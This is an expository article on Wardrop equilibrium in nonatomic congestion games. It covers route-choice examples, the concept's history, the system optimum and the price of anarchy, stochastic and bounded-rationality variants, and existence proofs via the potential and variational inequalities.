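# Wardrop equilibrium in nonatomic congestion games: definition, existence, uniqueness and the response to public information about costs

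## Route choice as a game with many small agents

A nonatomic congestion game is a model of a large population whose members each choose among a few options, where an option costs more the more people choose it. The standard example is drivers choosing between roads. "Nonatomic" means that no agent is big enough to change any cost alone. A Wardrop equilibrium, named after the British traffic researcher John Glen Wardrop, is a division of the population among the options in which nobody could do better by choosing differently. Transport planners use it to forecast traffic. Economists and computer scientists also use it to study what happens when agents learn something about the costs, for instance from a traffic report that every driver hears. Such news can shorten or lengthen the average journey, depending on how drivers change their routes in response.

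Suppose that 4,000 commuters drive each morning from a suburb to a town, and each can take one of two roads. The ring road is wide and takes 25 minutes however many people use it. The direct road is short but narrow, and takes 10 minutes when empty plus 5 minutes for every thousand drivers on it. If all 4,000 took the direct road, the trip would last 30 minutes and some of them would do better on the ring road. If only 2,000 took it, the trip would last 20 minutes and drivers would start to switch from the ring road. Drivers stop switching when 3,000 are on the direct road, because 10 + 5 × 3 = 25 and the two roads then take equally long. They can reach this division without anyone organising it, but a different division would give a lower average time.

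### Resources, options and loads

Each commuter in the example is an agent, and the number of agents, counted in thousands, is the demand d = 4. Each road is a resource, whose cost rises or stays the same as more agents use it. The load x on a resource is the amount of the population that uses it, and the cost function c(x) gives the cost at each load. The direct road has c(x) = 10 + 5x and the ring road has c(x) = 25. The cost at zero load is called the free-flow cost, which is 10 minutes for the direct road and 25 minutes for the ring road.

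The cost of a trip can include more than time. Beckmann and McGuire (1955), in *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, counted fuel money, time, the nuisance of congestion and the risk of an accident. They argued that a driver who chooses consistently places an implicit money value on each of these, even if unaware of it, so one number can represent the whole trip. For practical forecasting, they used travel time instead.

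Real cost functions are seldom straight lines. Wardrop (1952), in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, reported that on the wider main streets of central London extra traffic hardly slowed vehicles at first and then slowed them steadily, while on narrow streets speeds fell from the start. For route choice, Wardrop assumed that speed falls in proportion to the added traffic x. The journey time is then b/(1 − x/p), where b is the time without the added traffic and p is the added flow at which the journey time becomes infinite. With b = 10 minutes and p = 2,000 vehicles an hour, the trip takes 20 minutes at 1,000 vehicles an hour and 40 minutes at 1,500. Straight lines keep the arithmetic short, and for most purposes we need only assume that the cost never falls as the load grows.

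Routes on a network can overlap, so an option is a set of resources, whereas with two separate roads each option is a single resource. The flow y on an option is the amount of the population that takes it. Suppose 4,000 drivers can choose among three routes into a town. Option 1 is the High Street followed by a bridge, option 2 is a bypass followed by the same bridge, and option 3 is a tunnel. If 1,000 drivers take option 1, 1,000 take option 2 and 2,000 take option 3, then y₁ = 1, y₂ = 1 and y₃ = 2, measured in thousands of drivers.

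| Resource | Cost function (minutes) | Options using it | Load (thousands) | Cost at that load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Street | 5 + 3x | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Bypass | 8 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Bridge | 4 + 2x | 1 and 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Tunnel | 10 + 3x | 3 | 2 | 16 |

The bridge carries both streams, so its load is y₁ + y₂ = 2. Each of the first two options costs 8 + 8 = 16 minutes and the tunnel also costs 16, so no driver has a reason to change. Written generally, for a resource r and an option o:

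- the flows are zero or positive and add up to demand: Σ yₒ = d;
- the load on a resource is xᵣ = Σ yₒ, summed over the options that contain r;
- the cost of an option is Σ cᵣ(xᵣ), summed over the resources in o.

Agents may also differ in what they can choose. Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues (2022), in *Public Signals in Network Congestion Games*, divide the population into groups, each with its own demand and options, and add the loads across groups. If a weight limit keeps lorries off the High Street, lorries form a group with two options instead of three, but they still lengthen cars' wait at the bridge.

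These formulas assume that the cost of a resource depends only on its own load and that the cost of an option is the sum of the costs of its resources. The survey *Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010) notes that the first assumption fails where streets cross at a junction and delay each other, or where traffic in one direction on a two-way street slows traffic in the other. The second fails when drivers dislike unpredictable journeys, because the variability of a trip need not be the sum of the variability of its parts. The model also treats loads as steady rates, as in a rush hour of constant intensity, so queues do not build up or drain away.

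### Choosing a destination

The definitions also apply to choices that don't involve roads. When people choose among beaches or clinics, each option consists of one resource, and the flow on the option equals the load. Suppose 300 patients choose between two walk-in clinics. The wait at the near clinic is half a minute times the number of patients who go there. The far clinic has more doctors, so its wait is only a quarter of a minute times the number of patients, but it takes 30 minutes longer to reach. If 140 patients go to the near clinic and 160 to the far one, each patient in the first group waits 70 minutes and each in the second spends 30 + 40 = 70 minutes, so this split is an equilibrium.

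Deciding whether to enter a market works the same way. *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2025) treats congestion games together with Cournot games, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In the simplest Cournot game, a firm only decides whether to enter. Suppose 3,000 traders could each open a stall, a stall earns 60 − 20x when x thousand traders open one, and staying at home earns 20. Traders enter until 2,000 have done so. Subtracting each payoff from 60 turns it into a cost, so entering costs 20x and staying out, which corresponds to taking the ring road, costs 40. The subtraction doesn't change the traders' choices, because each takes exactly one option and only the differences between options matter.

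The analogy fails when an option improves as more people choose it. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a platform that has little value to its first users, gains value as others join and loses it when crowded. In a population of size 1, joining gives a payoff of 4y if the share y that joins is below one half and 4 − 4y if it is above, while staying away gives a certain payoff of 1. Nobody then gains by switching if no one joins, a quarter join, or three quarters join. Congestion games exclude this self-reinforcement when their costs never fall as use increases.

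People often choose where to go and how to get there at the same time. The model can handle this by joining all destinations to one artificial end point. Suppose the routes in the table now lead to the seaside. The High Street and the bypass both go to a north beach, and the bridge becomes an imaginary road from that beach to the end point, whose "travel time" of 4 + 2x represents the unpleasantness of a crowded beach. The tunnel becomes a real road to a south beach, with cost 6 + x, followed by an imaginary road to the end point, with cost 4 + 2x. Every trip now has the same origin and end point, and choosing a route also means choosing a beach. As before, 2,000 people go to each beach and everyone bears a cost of 16. Visitors from other towns can share the end point, and an imaginary road straight from home to the end point represents not going at all.

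Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies*, credit Stella Dafermos with showing in 1976 that abstract networks of this sort can represent the choice of origin and destination as well as route. From the late 1950s, planners forecast travel in separate steps, fixing the number of trips to each place before assigning those trips to roads. The travel times from the last step can contradict those assumed in the earlier one. A joint model avoids this by solving for trips and routes together.

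### Why a continuum

On the direct road in the first example, one extra driver adds 5/1,000 of a minute, or 0.3 seconds, to everybody's journey. A commuter who ignores this when comparing the two roads is wrong by 0.3 seconds. Beckmann and McGuire based their analysis on the same observation that each road user treats traffic conditions as given, although all users' decisions together determine them. They noted exceptions, such as a large trucking enterprise near its own terminals, or the armed forces.

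A continuum model takes the approximation to its limit. It treats the population as a quantity that can be divided as finely as one likes, so each agent's effect on the load is exactly zero. Together, however, the 3,000 drivers on the direct road add 15 minutes to the trip.

The nonatomic limit leaves out some equilibria that exist when agents are large. Suppose four hauliers replace the commuters, and each sends 1,000 lorries by a single road. If three use the direct road, both roads take 25 minutes and no haulier gains by moving. Two hauliers on each road is also an equilibrium. The direct road then takes 20 minutes and the ring road 25, but a haulier who switched from the ring road would raise the direct road's time to 25 and gain nothing. With n equal agents, the equilibrium loads on the direct road are those between 3 − 4/n thousand and 3 thousand vehicles that whole agents can make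 up. This range is 1,000 lorries wide with four agents and one car wide with 4,000.

General results support the example. Correa and Stier-Moses cite a proof by Alain Haurie and Patrice Marcotte that the equilibrium of a network game with finitely many players approaches a Wardrop equilibrium as the number of players increases. Igal Milchtaich's *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* replaces each player with m small copies and lets m grow. If the limiting game has a single equilibrium, the equilibria of the finite games converge to it.

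The continuum also makes the mathematics easier. A flow can take any value, not just whole numbers of drivers, so ordinary calculus applies. It records how many agents take each option, but not which ones. Koessler and colleagues write that equilibrium concepts that follow every player are often "cumbersome and computationally intractable" in large games.

### Where the model came from

The idea predates the term "Wardrop equilibrium". Correa and Stier-Moses find the same notion of route choice in the work of the German writer Johann Georg Kohl in 1841 and the American economist Frank Knight in 1924. The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), describes two roads from A to D on which carts spread themselves until the "trouble" of driving is equal. He adds that a tax on one of the roads could improve on this outcome.

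Economists now read Pigou's passage about roads as the origin of congestion charging, but *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013) shows that he meant it to illustrate a general claim that competitive industries with diminishing returns produce too much. Knight gave the example its lasting form, with a broad, badly surfaced road that never congests and a better but narrow one that does. He used it to argue against Pigou that a private owner of the narrow road would charge the efficient toll without being told to. Pigou dropped the roads from the second edition of his book. Transport economists took them up again in the 1950s, perhaps because a widely used book of readings had reprinted Knight's article in 1952.

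Wardrop did this work at Britain's Road Research Laboratory and presented it to civil engineers in London on 24 January 1952. Forecasters at the time guessed the speeds on a planned road and then assigned every vehicle to its quickest route. Wardrop pointed out that speeds depend on flows, so the diverted traffic changes the speeds the forecast assumed. The paper sets out two rules for dividing traffic over alternative routes, one in which all the routes in use take equally long and one in which the average journey time is as short as possible. Wardrop thought the first was more likely in practice. The paper works through a hypothetical case with three routes and covers networks in one short paragraph.

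Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten began work on the network problem in 1951 at the Cowles Commission, an economics research group in Chicago. Their *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (1955), a RAND report that Yale University Press published as a book in 1956, showed that the equilibrium of an entire network can be found by minimising a single quantity, now called the potential. They also let demand respond to cost, so that some people stay at home when the roads are full. They offered no method of computation because computers were too primitive, and they acknowledged that a static equilibrium only partly describes traffic that changes through the day. According to Boyce and colleagues, no reviewer grasped the importance of the network result, and more than a decade passed before researchers took it up.

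Abraham Charnes and William Cooper noticed in 1958 that traffic equilibrium resembles the equilibrium John Nash had defined for games. Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, which cites Charnes and Cooper, studied games in which finitely many players, each of non-negligible size, choose sets of resources. It proved that these games, called congestion games, always have an equilibrium in which no player randomises. Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, extended Nash's existence theorem to games with a continuum of players, which need not involve congestion, using tools that economists had developed for markets with a continuum of traders. The nonatomic congestion game combines Rosenthal's resources with Schmeidler's continuum of individually negligible players.

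## What a Wardrop equilibrium is, and what it is not

The concept began as the first of Wardrop's two rules for dividing traffic in *Some Theoretical Aspects*. Under this rule, all the routes in use take equally long, and a single driver who tried an unused route would need more time. Wardrop expected traffic to settle into this pattern because a driver who could save time on another route would switch to it. Comfort and the state of the road also influence drivers, but Wardrop saw no easy way to allow for them.

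Today's definition is slightly looser than Wardrop's because it allows an unused route to be exactly as fast as the routes in use. In the example of the ring road (25 minutes at any load) and the direct road (10 minutes plus 5 for every thousand drivers), suppose there are 3,000 commuters instead of 4,000. If they all take the direct road, it takes 25 minutes, the same as the empty ring road. Nobody would gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium under today's definition, although it does not satisfy Wardrop's original wording.

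### The condition and its equivalent forms

Write yₒ for the flow on option o and cₒ(y) for what that option costs when the whole flow is y. A flow that meets the demand is a Wardrop equilibrium if, for every pair of available options o and p,

yₒ > 0 implies cₒ(y) ≤ cₚ(y).

If drivers use both o and p, the condition applies in both directions, so the two cost the same. An unused option may cost more than a used one, but not less.

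Suppose a main road has cost x when its load is x, a side road has cost 2x at the same load, and total demand is 1. If everyone took the main road, its cost would be 1 and the empty side road's would be 0, so this is not an equilibrium. Neither is putting everyone on the side road. At equilibrium, both roads must carry traffic and have the same cost, so the main road carries twice as much traffic as the side road. The flows are 2/3 and 1/3, and every driver's cost is 2/3.

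With more roads, one also has to find out which of them drivers use. Wardrop did this by working backwards from the journey time. A new road that costs 1 + x stays empty at first, because its free-flow cost of 1 is above the current common cost of 2/3. If demand rises to 3 and drivers use all three roads at a common cost t, the main road carries t, the side road t/2 and the new road t − 1. These loads must add up to 3, so t = 1.6 and the loads are 1.6, 0.8 and 0.6. If t had been below 1, the new road would have been empty and the sum would have included only the other two.

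When agents belong to groups with different options, the condition applies within each group. Suppose half the traffic on the main and side roads is lorries, which may use only the side road. All the cars then take the main road at a cost of 1/2 each, and each lorry has a cost of 1. This is an equilibrium although the two roads have unequal costs, because the lorries cannot switch and the cars would not gain by switching.

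Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2021), in *Information Design in Large Anonymous Games*, write the condition as a product. For all o and p,

yₒ cₒ(y) ≤ yₒ cₚ(y).

If o is unused, both sides are zero and the inequality holds whatever the costs are. If o is in use, dividing by yₒ gives the earlier condition. Because the product form applies whether or not o is used, one can add it up or average it over several situations, which is convenient when costs are uncertain and the same agents face different flows in different states.

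Adding up over options gives a third form, which Correa and Stier-Moses credit to Michael Smith. For every other flow z that meets the same demand,

Σ cₒ(y) yₒ ≤ Σ cₒ(y) zₒ.

Both sides of the inequality use the costs at the equilibrium y. If those costs stayed fixed, no other division of the population would have a lower total cost, because every agent already uses a cheapest option. Conversely, if some agents were using an option that cost more than another, moving them to the cheaper one would lower the right-hand side and break the inequality. But y need not have the lowest total cost, because the actual costs change when agents move.

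A stricter test requires that no block of agents could gain by moving together. Roughgarden and Tardos start from this test in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* and show that it is equivalent to Wardrop's condition when costs are continuous and never fall as loads grow. A larger block only makes the new option more crowded, so a block cannot gain if a single agent cannot. The equivalence fails for the platform in the previous section that improves as people join. Nobody gains by being the first to join, since staying away gives a payoff of 1, but if 40 per cent of the population joined at once, each of them would get 1.6.

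### Populations of finite size

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The definition resembles Wardrop's, but a player in a finite game has some weight, which adds to the load on any road the player switches to. A driver of weight w on the main road therefore has to compare its present cost with the side road's cost after the side road's load has risen by w.

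Suppose ten drivers, each of weight 1/10, choose between the main road and the side road. In equilibrium, seven take the main road, which costs 0.7, and three take the side road, which costs 0.6. The costs differ, but a driver who moved to the side road would raise its cost to 0.8. With 100 drivers, the split is 67 to 33, and the costs are 0.67 and 0.66. For n drivers, the equilibrium share on the main road lies between 2/3 − 1/(3n) and 2/3 + 2/(3n), so it approaches the Wardrop share of 2/3 as n grows.

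Players may also randomise. If all ten drivers use the same probability, each takes the main road with probability 19/27, or about 0.70, and the share of traffic on the main road has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. With 10,000 drivers, the probability is almost exactly 2/3 and the standard deviation is half a percentage point.

Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020), in *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games*, prove that this happens in general when each player must send all its traffic by one option. They consider a sequence of games with the same resources and the same finite list of player types, where a type fixes the options a player may choose. Costs are continuous and never fall with load. The number of players goes to infinity, the largest player's weight goes to zero, and the total demand of each type approaches a fixed amount. Players may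 differ in weight, and they may randomise because games with unequal weights need not have an equilibrium without randomisation. The flows in any sequence of Nash equilibria then come arbitrarily close to the set of Wardrop equilibria of the limiting game. If costs strictly increase with load, the loads converge to a single limit.

The proof has two steps. First, the players randomise independently, so the variance of the load on any resource is at most a quarter of the sum of the squared weights. That sum is at most the largest weight times total demand, so it goes to zero as the largest weight does, and the random loads converge to constants. For example, 100 drivers of weight 1/100 give a variance of at most 1/400, or a standard deviation of at most 0.05. Second, the load a player adds by switching to a new option also goes to zero, so the inequality that defines a Nash equilibrium becomes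 Wardrop's.

The condition on the largest weight is essential. Suppose a haulier sends two fifths of all traffic in a single convoy, and the other three fifths is split among more and more, smaller and smaller cars. If the convoy takes the side road and all the cars take the main road, the convoy's cost is 0.8 and each car's cost is 0.6. The convoy's cost would be 1 on the main road, and a car's cost would be at least 0.8 on the side road, so neither the convoy nor any car gains by switching. The loads stay at 0.6 and 0.4 instead of approaching 2/3 and 1/3, however many cars there are.

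A different limit arises if drivers keep their size but each is on the road only with a small probability. Cominetti and colleagues show that the number of drivers on each road then remains random and follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare, independent events. The mean numbers form a Wardrop equilibrium of a game with altered costs, because each driver's own car adds to the traffic they meet. Suppose that a trip takes one minute per car on the main road and two minutes per car on the side road, and that three cars are out on average. If x and x′ are the average numbers of cars on the main road and the side road, equal times require 1 + x = 2(1 + x′). This gives 7/3 and 2/3 cars, where the ordinary Wardrop calculation gives 2 and 1. On a busy road one extra car makes little difference, so the two calculations nearly agree. Cominetti and colleagues regard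 the Poisson version as more realistic for traffic that varies from day to day, and they illustrate it with two years of Thursday-morning counts from a road in Dublin.

Some players can split their traffic, such as a haulier with a fleet of lorries or a company that routes data. Haurie and Marcotte's *On the Relationship Between Nash-Cournot and Wardrop Equilibria* (1983; journal version 1985) gives the earliest proof that Nash equilibria converge to a Wardrop equilibrium, and its players are of this kind. Each serves one origin and destination and faces a demand that responds to cost. The proof replaces every player with n identical copies and lets n grow.

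The difference can be large when there are few players. Suppose total traffic is 1, a wide road always has cost 1, and a narrow road has cost x when it carries traffic x. Let n equal hauliers each divide their own share between the roads. A haulier with f on the narrow road has marginal cost x + f there, because extra traffic incurs cost x and also slows the f already on it. Each haulier therefore adds traffic to the narrow road until x + f = 1. Since f = x/n, the narrow road carries n/(n + 1).

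| Hauliers | Load on the narrow road | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.778 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.917 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Wardrop equilibrium | 1 | 1 |

Costs rise with the number of hauliers because each of them takes account only of the delay to its own lorries.

### The system optimum

A single haulier who controlled all the traffic would choose the flow with the lowest total cost, which is the system optimum described by Wardrop's second rule. Wardrop noted that the average journey time is the number of vehicles on the roads divided by the rate at which they set out, so the optimum is also the flow with the fewest vehicles on the roads at any moment. If 1,000 vehicles an hour set out and the average trip takes 15 minutes, 250 are on the roads at once. Cutting the average to 12 minutes would reduce that to 200.

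The wide road and the narrow road are the standard modern form of Pigou's example. In the Wardrop equilibrium every driver takes the narrow road, because its cost never exceeds 1, and every driver's cost is 1. If a fraction x of drivers takes the narrow road, the total cost is x² + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Drivers on the narrow road then have a cost of 1/2 and those on the wide road still have a cost of 1, so half the drivers are better off than in the equilibrium and nobody is worse off. This split is not an equilibrium, because each driver on the wide road could halve their cost by switching.

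Drivers fail to reach the optimum because they do not bear the delay they cause to others, which economists call an externality. If c(x) is the cost of a road with traffic x and c′(x) is its slope, each unit of extra traffic bears c(x) itself and adds x · c′(x) to the total cost of the traffic already there. In the commuter example, 3,000 drivers take the direct road at equilibrium, and one more would delay each of them by 0.3 seconds, or 15 minutes in all. A trip on the direct road therefore adds 25 + 15 = 40 minutes to total travel time, while a trip on the ring road adds 25. The optimum puts 1,500 drivers on the direct road, which then takes 17.5 minutes, and lowers the average travel time from 25 minutes to about 22.2.

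The optimum is itself an equilibrium if one replaces each cost c(x) with the marginal cost c(x) + x · c′(x). Roughgarden and Tardos credit this result to Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten and to a later paper by Stella Dafermos and Frederick Sparrow. It holds when the total cost x · c(x) on each road is convex, meaning that each additional driver adds at least as much to the total as the one before. A toll equal to x · c′(x) at the optimum makes drivers face the marginal cost. In Pigou's example the toll on the narrow road is 1/2, and everybody's cost is then 1, either as time on the wide road or as half time and half money on the narrow one. This is the same as before the toll, so the whole saving of 1/4 goes to whoever collects the toll, and drivers gain only if they get some of it back.

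Equilibrium and optimum can also coincide. On the main road and the side road, which cost x and 2x, the marginal costs are 2x and 4x. Doubling every cost doesn't change which road is cheaper, so the equilibrium split of 2/3 to 1/3 is also optimal. The same holds on any network where the cost of each road is proportional to its load. Every road still has an externality, but it is the same fraction of the cost everywhere, so it doesn't distort the choice between roads. In Pigou's example it does, because a trip on the wide road delays nobody.

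### How much worse the equilibrium can be

The ratio of the total cost at equilibrium to the total cost at the optimum is 4/3 in Pigou's example and about 1.13 for the commuters. The price of anarchy of a class of games, a term Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 2001, is the largest value this ratio can take in that class. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that it is 4/3 when all costs are affine, meaning of the form ax + b with a and b zero or positive. The bound holds for any network, including Braess's, where opening a new road makes every journey longer.

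The proof builds up the optimal flow in two stages. With affine costs, halving the equilibrium flow on every road gives the best way to send half of the demand, and this costs at least a quarter of the equilibrium total. Sending the other half adds at least half of the equilibrium total, because each road's marginal cost at half the load equals the cost to each driver at the full load. Any flow that meets the whole demand therefore costs at least three quarters of the equilibrium total. In Pigou's example, the first half of the traffic costs 1/4 on the narrow road, and the second half adds at least 1/2.

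Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2008) give a later, shorter argument in *A geometric approach to the price of anarchy in nonatomic congestion games*, starting from the inequality with fixed costs. Let x be the equilibrium load on a road and z its load in the optimum, and let E and O be the total costs of the equilibrium and the optimum.

1. At the equilibrium costs, the optimal loads cost at least as much as the equilibrium loads, so E ≤ Σ c(x) z, where the sum runs over all roads.
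2. Each term c(x) z equals c(z) z + [c(x) − c(z)] z. The parts c(z) z add up to O.
3. With c(x) = ax + b, the remaining part is a(x − z)z. It is largest when z is half of x, where it equals ax²/4, and this is at most a quarter of c(x) x.
4. Hence E ≤ O + E/4, which gives E ≤ (4/3) O.

For the narrow road x is 1 and z is 1/2, so step 3 holds with equality and no smaller bound is possible.

Steeper costs make the equilibrium worse relative to the optimum. If the narrow road costs x⁴ instead of x, everybody still takes it, at a cost of 1. The optimum moves about a third of the drivers to the wide road, which cuts the narrow road's cost to 0.2 and the total to about 0.465. The ratio is 2.151, which Correa and colleagues give as the worst case for all polynomials of degree up to four with nonnegative coefficients. Transport planners commonly use cost functions of degree four. The worst case is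 1.626 for quadratic costs and 1.896 for cubic costs, and the ratio grows without limit as the degree increases.

Roughgarden and Tardos show that if costs are continuous and never fall with load, an equilibrium never costs more than the optimum for twice the demand, however steep the costs are. If costs are affine, it never costs more than the optimum for 5/4 of the demand. In Pigou's example with a demand of 5/4, the optimum sends 1/2 by the narrow road and 3/4 by the wide road, for a total cost of exactly 1, which is also the equilibrium cost for the original demand of 1.

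Real networks seem to do much better than the worst case. Correa and colleagues report computational studies in which the largest ratio over several realistic instances was 1.15. They attribute the difference to the free-flow cost, which is a large part of any real journey and is unaffected by congestion. According to 2005 figures, rush-hour trips in Los Angeles, then the most congested US city, took 1.75 times as long as trips on empty roads. If no road took more than 1.75 times its free-flow time, the bound of 2.151 would fall to about 1.30. This is only a rough guide, because 1.75 is a citywide average and some roads are worse.

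### Agents who misjudge costs

In Wardrop's model, drivers know the exact cost of every route. Daganzo and Sheffi (1977), in *On Stochastic Models of Traffic Assignment*, extended his criterion to drivers who perceive each route's true cost plus a random error, and defined the stochastic user equilibrium. Each driver takes the route with the lowest perceived cost, and in equilibrium no driver believes that another route would be better. In a large population, the share of drivers on a route equals the probability that it has the lowest perceived cost, given the true costs that those shares produce.

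Let s be the share of drivers on the main road, which costs s, while the side road costs 2(1 − s). The side road then costs 2 − 3s more than the main road. Suppose that each driver misjudges this difference by an error that is equally likely to take any value between −e and e. The main road seems cheaper to a share 1/2 + (2 − 3s)/(2e) of drivers, and setting this equal to s gives s = (e + 2)/(2e + 3). With e = 1, the share is 3/5, and the true costs are 0.6 on the main road and 0.8 on the side road. Each driver on the side road could save time by switching alone but believes otherwise. As the errors shrink, the share approaches the Wardrop equilibrium value of 2/3, and as they grow, it approaches 1/2.

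The errors raise the average true cost here from 0.667 to 0.68. In Pigou's example, the same calculation puts a share (e + 1)/(2e + 1) of drivers on the narrow road, or 2/3 when e = 1. The errors then lower the average cost from 1 to 7/9, because some drivers take the wide road by mistake and reduce congestion on the narrow one. These figures assume that the random term is a mistake. If it stands for something the driver cares about, such as scenery or a dislike of traffic lights, the true cost should include it, and a driver on the side road has chosen well.

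The two concepts also differ on slow routes. In a Wardrop equilibrium, the new road costing 1 + x stays empty as long as the other roads cost less than 1. In a stochastic user equilibrium, a few drivers take even a very slow road, because the error distributions that planners usually assume have no upper limit. The number who do so depends on the assumed distribution and its spread, which the modeller has to estimate, whereas Wardrop's condition needs only the cost functions and the demand.

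### Agents who accept nearly the best option

Drivers may also know the costs well enough but not bother to change route for a small gain. In a boundedly rational equilibrium, every option in use is within some tolerance of the cheapest. Roughgarden and Tardos define it for agents who notice a difference only if one route costs more than 1 + ε times as much as another. The condition becomes

yₒ > 0 implies cₒ(y) ≤ (1 + ε) cₚ(y),

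and ε = 0 gives back Wardrop's.

With a tolerance of 10 per cent, the main road and the side road are in equilibrium whenever the main road carries between 0.645 and 0.688 of the traffic. The exact equilibrium, 2/3, is in this range, but every flow in the range meets the definition equally well. A split of 7 to 3 among ten drivers is outside the range because the costs, 0.7 and 0.6, differ by a sixth, while a split of 67 to 33 among 100 drivers is inside it because the costs differ by 1.5 per cent. When no single player can change the cost of a road by much, an equilibrium among finitely many players who cannot split their traffic is thus also a near-equilibrium in Wardrop's sense, and Roughgarden and Tardos use this link to bound its cost.

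The average cost in this example hardly changes with the tolerance ε and stays below 0.669 throughout the range. The worst case is more sensitive to ε, since with affine costs the ratio of the average cost to the optimum can reach (4 + 4ε)/(3 − ε), which is 1.52 at a tolerance of 10 per cent (ε = 0.1), compared with 1.33 for exact equilibria.

The tolerance can also be a number of minutes. If the commuters ignore any saving of five minutes or less, the direct road can carry anything from 2,000 drivers, when it takes 20 minutes, to all 4,000, when it takes 30. The average journey then takes between 22.5 and 30 minutes, compared with exactly 25 at the Wardrop equilibrium. The outcome depends on where the commuters start. If they all start on the ring road, they move to the direct road until it has 2,000 drivers and switching would save only five minutes. If they all start on the direct road,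 nobody moves, and a traffic report that changes the expected times by a minute or two may not change that.

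## When an equilibrium exists

A line or two of algebra was enough to find an equilibrium in the examples so far, but a city network has too many routes for that. Even a network of two roads may have no equilibrium if the cost of one jumps at some load. The three main ways of proving existence all require continuous costs. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten minimised the potential, which works when the cost of each resource depends only on its own load. Michael Smith and Stella Dafermos used variational inequalities, which let the cost of a road depend on traffic elsewhere. David Schmeidler let costs differ between agents.

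### Minimising the potential

The potential of a flow is

P = Σ ∫₀ˣ c(t) dt,

where the sum runs over resources and x is the load on each. It is the area under each cost function up to the load. If agents set out one after another and each paid the cost at the moment of joining, P would be the total they paid. For the 4,000 commuters, with x thousand on the direct road (10 + 5x minutes) and the rest on the ring road (25 minutes),

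P = 10x + 2.5x² + 25(4 − x) = 100 − 15x + 2.5x².

The potential is smallest at x = 3, which is the equilibrium. Total travel time is smallest at x = 1.5, so the potential is not the total travel time, and no agent has a reason to minimize the potential.

The proof has four premises:

- there are finitely many resources and options, and the demand of each group is fixed;
- the cost of a resource is a continuous function of its own load;
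- that cost is the same for every agent who uses the resource;
- the cost of an option is the sum of the costs of its resources.

It does not assume that costs rise with load. The steps are as follows.

1. Each flow lies between zero and the group's demand, and a limit of feasible flows is feasible, so the set of feasible flows is compact, meaning closed and bounded. P is continuous, and a continuous function on a compact set has a minimum. Let y be a flow that attains it.
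2. Suppose some group uses option o at y, and p is another option available to that group. Move a small amount ε from o to p. The load rises by ε on resources that belong only to p, falls by ε on those that belong only to o, and stays the same on any that belong to both.
3. The area under c up to x grows at the rate c(x) as x grows. P therefore starts to change at the rate cₚ(y) − cₒ(y).
4. Since y minimises P, this rate cannot be negative. Hence cₒ(y) ≤ cₚ(y), which is Wardrop's condition.

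The minimum may lie at the edge of the feasible set. Suppose the main road costs x when a share x of traffic takes it, and the side road costs twice the share that takes it. The potential P is then x²/2 + (1 − x)², which falls until x = 2/3. If half the traffic is lorries that may use only the side road, x cannot exceed 1/2, so the minimum is at 1/2, with every car on the main road. In *Informational Braess' Paradox* (2016), Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues apply the same argument to drivers who know different parts of a road network, minimising P over flows in which drivers use only routes they know.

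If costs never fall with load, the converse also holds, and every equilibrium minimises P. Take an equilibrium with load x on some resource and any other feasible flow with load z there. The cost between x and z is at least c(x) if z is larger than x, and at most c(x) if z is smaller, so the integral of c from x to z is at least c(x)(z − x) in both cases. Summing over resources shows that P at the other flow exceeds P at the equilibrium by at least Σ c(x)(z − x). This sum is nonnegative because, with costs fixed at their equilibrium values, no other feasible flow has a lower total cost.

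The platform that improves as people join shows why the converse needs this premise. Subtracting payoffs from 4 gives a cost of 3 for staying away. Joining costs 4 − 4y when the share y who join is below one half and 4y when it is above. The three equilibria have different potentials:

| Share who join | Potential |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1/4 | 3.125 |
| 3/4 | 2.875 |

Only the last equilibrium minimises P, and P is largest at the middle one. The slope of P is zero there, as Wardrop's condition requires, but if a few more people join, joining becomes the better choice and others follow.

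The potential also gives a way to compute an equilibrium. The Frank–Wolfe method finds the options with the lowest cost at the current flow and constructs a second flow that sends everyone by those options. It then moves to the point on the line between the two flows where P is lowest, and repeats. If all the commuters start on the direct road, that road takes 30 minutes and the ring road takes 25, so the second flow puts everyone on the ring road. Between these two flows, P is lowest when 3,000 commuters take the direct road, so the method reaches the equilibrium in one step. On larger networks the method tends to zigzag, but Correa and Stier-Moses reported in 2010 that most commercial forecasting software used it.

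Rosenthal's congestion games also have a potential. For a resource used by n players, the sum c(1) + c(2) + … + c(n) replaces the area under the cost curve, and the potential is the total of these sums over all resources. When one player switches, the potential changes by exactly the change in that player's own cost, so an arrangement with the lowest potential is a Nash equilibrium.

When costs are continuous and never fall with load, small errors in the cost functions change equilibrium costs only slightly. *A Combinatorial Characterization of Immunity to the Strong Braess Paradox* (2026) proves that if the cost functions approach a limit, each group's equilibrium cost approaches its value in the limiting game.

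### Costs that depend on traffic elsewhere

At a junction, traffic on one street delays traffic on another. The potential survives if the effect is symmetric, meaning that an extra car on the first street adds as much to the cost of the second as an extra car on the second adds to the cost of the first. Otherwise one can work directly with the inequality that compares an equilibrium y with other flows at the equilibrium costs. Rearranged, it becomes

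Σ cₒ(y)(zₒ − yₒ) ≥ 0 for every feasible flow z.

A condition of this form is a variational inequality, which Smith used in *The existence, uniqueness and stability of traffic equilibria* (1979). In *Traffic Equilibrium and Variational Inequalities* (1980), Dafermos proved existence for networks in which the cost of using a road may depend on the traffic on other roads, or on other kinds of traffic on the same road.

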